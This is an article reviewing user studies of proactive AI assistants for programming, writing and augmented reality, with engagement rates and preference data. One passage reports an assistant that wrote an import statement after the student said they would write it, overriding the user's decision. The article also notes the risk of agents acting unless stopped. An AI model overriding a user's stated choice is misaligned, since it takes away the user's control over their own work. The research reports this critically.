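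The assistant made suggestions when a student had been inactive for five seconds, but at most once every 20 seconds. If the student ran the program and got an error, it offered help immediately. Each student tried one of three versions. The basic version worked as described. Another added a button that previewed a suggestion in the code and let the student accept the change. A more persistent version could make suggestions every five seconds instead of every 20, offered five at a time instead of three, and left out some guiding prompts.

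| Version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant, but each has a standard error of five or six points, so the experiment can't show which version helped most. Preferences differed more clearly. Students got more done with the persistent version than with ordinary chat, yet fewer than half preferred it, and many found it distracting or annoying. They expanded more of its suggestions per task than students with the basic version (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1), though neither difference was statistically significant. Since the persistent version differed in three ways, its frequency may not have been the only problem.

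A more serious weakness of the comparison with ordinary chat is that the ordinary assistant couldn't see the student's code, and one student called it "pretty useless" for that reason. Some of the gain may have come from access to the code, not from unprompted help. But some students said they hadn't known what to ask, or that the suggestions raised problems they hadn't considered, and better access alone wouldn't have solved that. On the tasks that involved building a small system, 33.3% of the programs written with suggestions included tests, compared with 13.3% of those written without, although the instructions asked for tests in both cases.

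Students could also formally accept or reject a suggestion, but did so only 75 times. Of the 69 they accepted, 18 proposed new features and 18 pointed out hidden bugs. Five of the six they rejected would have made the code more efficient or better organised. The researchers were scoring whether the code worked, so these students weren't trying to improve its efficiency or organisation, though that is often worth doing.

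### An assistant that edits the code

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant with more freedom, which could insert, delete and replace code without being asked. It used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, such as an event scheduler, using a different version of the assistant for each. The "prompt-only" version responded only to messages and to comments in the code. The "hidden" version acted unprompted but didn't show where it was working. The "visible" version followed the same timing rules but had its own cursor and a bubble that described what it was doing. Students could also attach a conversation with it to a particular line of code.

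| | Prompt-only | Hidden | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of disruption (out of 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions (out of 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Seconds to interpret each response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |

Both unprompted versions were significantly more disruptive than the prompt-only one. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible cursor and attached conversations eased the disruption, but the difference between the hidden and visible versions wasn't statistically significant. Several students felt more efficient with unprompted help, and they interpreted each response faster, but the average time per program was about 17 minutes, with no significant difference between versions.

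The researchers logged 1,004 episodes of interaction. An episode began when the student or the assistant sent a message and ended when the student moved on. They counted a disruption when a student turned to look at something the assistant had started, found it unhelpful and interruptive, and dismissed or reversed it. This narrow definition leaves out messages that a student ignored but that still broke their concentration, and changes that a student accepted and later regretted.

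Six timing rules produced 398 unprompted interventions. Students engaged with 53% of them, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. The rules worked very differently:

- **After a change of several lines, such as pasting code:** Students engaged 73% of the time.
- **After a comment:** They engaged 69% of the time, but this rule also caused disruptions. Some students write comments as notes to themselves, and the assistant treated these as requests.
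- **After running the program:** They engaged 67% of the time.
- **After finishing a block of code:** They ignored about half of the interventions, many of which only acknowledged the code and offered further help.
- **After selecting code for 15 seconds:** Some students select code to focus their own attention, so the assistant often misread this too.
- **After 30 seconds of inactivity:** This rule worked poorly because students had often stopped to think.

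The inactivity rule was based on research suggesting that interruptions do the least harm when people's mental workload is low. But a pause can mean that someone is stuck, resting or thinking hard.

Students generally wanted help with debugging and at the boundaries between stages, and wanted to be left alone while writing code they had already planned. Pu and colleagues report that the largest number of disruptions came during this writing stage. But it was also when students interacted with the assistant most. Converting the paper's percentages into counts gives a different picture:

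| Stage | Episodes | Disruptions | Share that were disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing planned code | 384 | 18 | 5% |
| Debugging | 265 | 4 | 2% |
| Restructuring working code | 55 | 1 | 2% |
| Everything else, mainly designing, analysing and tidying code | 300 | 32 | 11% |

(The total is 55, not 48, presumably because it includes the prompt-only version, which students sometimes triggered by accident.) Debugging was a good time to help by either measure. But an episode was about twice as likely to be disruptive when students were designing, analysing or tidying code as when they were writing it. Students started some of the episodes, so these rates don't measure how risky an unprompted intervention was at each stage.

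Individual students also disagreed about immediate feedback after an error. Three welcomed it, while two worried that it would introduce more errors and make debugging harder. One student said they felt less ownership of the code as the assistant did more unprompted. Another said the assistant asked which of them should write an import statement, then wrote it anyway after the student answered that they would do it. The assistant had guessed correctly that the program needed the line, but it overrode the student's decision about who would write it.

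### Professional developers at work

Students in a laboratory don't have to maintain the code they write. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied 15 professional developers who used an assistant in their own projects for five working days. The assistant was part of an editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers worked. It could show a small notice offering to improve the code, but it wrote a suggestion only if the developer clicked the notice, and changed the code only if they then asked it to.

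The notice appeared 229 times, at three moments:

| Moment | Notices | Developer opened it | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After committing code (saving a finished set of changes to the project) | 155 | 52% | Not reported separately |
| After giving the AI an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After declining an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Opening a notice shows only that the developer was willing to look. The notices also differed in what they offered, with a review of finished work after a commit and alternatives or an explanation after a declined edit, so the results can't show whether good timing or more useful help made the difference. Still, the high dismissal rate after a declined edit makes sense, because the developer had just refused the AI's help. One developer compared these notices to advertising.

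Kuo and colleagues also report that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret unprompted suggestions and 101.4 seconds for requested ones. This is weak evidence that unprompted help is easier to understand. Of the requested suggestions, 42% were example snippets for the developer to adapt, compared with 15% of the unprompted ones. The rest were mostly ready-made changes. Timing also ended only when the developer accepted or copied a suggestion, so the figures leave out those that developers read and rejected. Finally, the researchers used a statistical test for matched pairs, but they had 33 unprompted sessions and 50 requested ones, and randomly chose 33 of each to make the numbers equal.

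About two thirds of the developers thought the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, but the study didn't measure whether it did. Only 27% considered its suggestions reliable. The share of notices that people opened stayed steady over the five days, so they might not have lost interest in the help. But the number of computers in use fell from 18 to eight, and people who disliked the notices may have been more likely to stop.

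### Writers who set the rules in advance

Researchers chose the timing rules for all these assistants. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) let users choose their own rules. The researchers, from Cornell University and Google DeepMind, asked 16 employees of a large software company to write whatever they liked in at least four sessions over a week.

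Participants created "partners" and gave each one a role, one or more events that could trigger it, and a condition written in plain language. One partner suggested examples from the Indian market when the writer discussed India. Another proposed thoughts for a character when it would help to know what the protagonist was thinking. When a trigger occurred, a Gemini model checked the draft, the writer's goal for the session and the last 15 seconds of typing, then chose at most two partners whose conditions were met.

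A chosen partner appeared as a small tag beside the draft, which faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. If the writer clicked on it, the partner displayed a suggestion in the form of a question. It added or changed text only if the writer clicked again, and the writer could then reverse the change. The 16 people received 1,100 of these tags:

| Trigger | Tags | Ignored | Opened only | Asked the partner to write |
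|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of 5 seconds | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Text selected for 5 seconds | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

As with the programmers, a pause was a poor sign that someone wanted help. Selecting text worked best, but it is close to a request, especially for people who know that it triggers a partner. Writers kept 84% of the text partners wrote for them. They were more reluctant to ask for text when the partner's role was to challenge their thinking, and several worried that always having the option would make them rely on it too much.

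Writers expressed their real preferences in the conditions they wrote. They turned on all three triggers for 31 of the 54 partners they created, but wrote specific conditions, such as "when my language is too casual". In effect, the writers supplied the possible goals, and the model only had to recognise when one applied. This reduces the risk of the assistant pursuing a goal the user doesn't want, but it requires users to predict their own needs. The writers used 35 of the partners in only one session, which suggests that such settings suit a particular piece of writing more than a person's writing in general.

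The partners also showed writers tags often, about one a minute if all the tags came from the 66 recorded sessions. Writers still rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for usefulness and 7.9 for timing. They said the tags felt unintrusive because they were small, stayed at the side and disappeared without a click.

A tag that is easy to ignore, like the speech assistant's raised hand, can be wrong more often and still be useful. If each tag takes one second of the writer's attention and writers open 42% of them, each opened suggestion has to save only 2.4 seconds, beyond the time spent reading it, to make up for all the tags. If each tag took ten seconds, an opened suggestion would have to save 24 seconds.

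The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that choosing the rules made the difference. In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant without such settings, which inferred what kind of help writers needed from their typing and their draft. Eleven people used it to write short stories and compared it with ordinary prompting. There was some evidence that it helped them express themselves and explore ideas, but they also reported problems with timing and control. In a second study, with ten people, writers engaged more with the suggestions when the assistant used their typing patterns as well as the draft. This suggests that typing patterns can help an assistant choose what to offer, even if a pause is a poor guide to when to offer it.

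### Answering with a nod

An offer takes less effort to answer if the person doesn't have to type or speak a full sentence. *Sensible Agent*, a Google project, tested this with an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's surroundings. The assistant looks at the scene, makes an offer and lets the person reply in ways that suit the situation, with a nod, a thumbs-up, a steady gaze or a short spoken answer. Someone cooking with both hands, for example, can nod.

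*Sensible Agent* (2025) compares this with an assistant that people had to ask aloud. Ten participants tried both in everyday situations, such as reading a menu or visiting a museum, which were either staged or shown as 360-degree videos.

| | Voice requests | Unprompted offers |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per interaction | 16.4 | 28.5 |
| Mental demand (out of 100) | 65.0 | 21.1 |
| Effort (out of 100) | 67.2 | 20.3 |
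| Preference (out of 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |

The unprompted assistant was slower because it had to make an offer and wait for a reply, whereas a voice request went straight to an answer. In *Sensible Agent*, Google's summary of the project, Du and Lee (2025) argue that people's strong preference for the unprompted assistant suggests the delay was acceptable. The timing may also favour voice requests, because participants tapped the headset when they were ready, so any time they had already spent working out what to ask may not have counted.

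The study provides little evidence about when to interrupt, because an experimenter activated the assistant after the participant's tap, so offers never arrived at a bad moment. Making replies easy also creates a risk that people will accept something by accident. The headset selected an option when the participant looked at it for 3.5 seconds, and five participants said this sometimes conflicted with reading. Some deliberately looked away to avoid selecting anything. In this study, an accidental choice only brought up unwanted information, but selecting by gaze would be a poor way to authorise a payment.

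### When help was welcome

People were most receptive when they had just finished something and the assistant had something substantial to respond to, such as a set of committed changes or the output of a program. Finishing something wasn't enough by itself. Writers ignored most of the tags that followed a sentence, and programmers ignored about half of the interventions that followed a block of code. People reach these points often and usually know what they want to do next.

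They differed more in what they found intrusive. Students disliked a constant stream of suggestions and edits that appeared without warning, while developers disliked being offered more help just after refusing some. Frequency can't explain all of this, since the writers were content with about one tag a minute. They could ignore a tag and keep writing, whereas a student whose code had just changed had to work out what the assistant had done.

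Users' preferences often didn't match differences in speed, as was also true of people using robot arms. Chen and colleagues' persistent version increased students' output but appealed to fewer than half of them. Pu and colleagues' students felt more efficient with unprompted help but didn't finish sooner, and the headset users preferred the slower assistant. Effort and control seem to explain these preferences better than speed does. People's reports of time saved are therefore a poor substitute for measurements, and even measured savings poorly predict whether people will keep the assistant turned on.

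The studies are small, and most participants were students or people who work with software. None lasted more than about a week per person. Satisfaction rose over the writers' sessions, with no sign of novelty wearing off, but four sessions are too few to show how people would feel after months. The models are also old by current standards, particularly the 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer ones would presumably make fewer irrelevant suggestions, but they would still have to interpret the same ambiguous pauses, and a student might still want to write their own import statement.

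The people in these studies could also ignore or undo nearly everything the assistants did. When a writer kept typing, the tag faded and the draft stayed the same, so not responding counted as a no. But if an agent will send an email in 15 seconds unless someone stops it, a user who isn't paying attention would send the email without deciding to.
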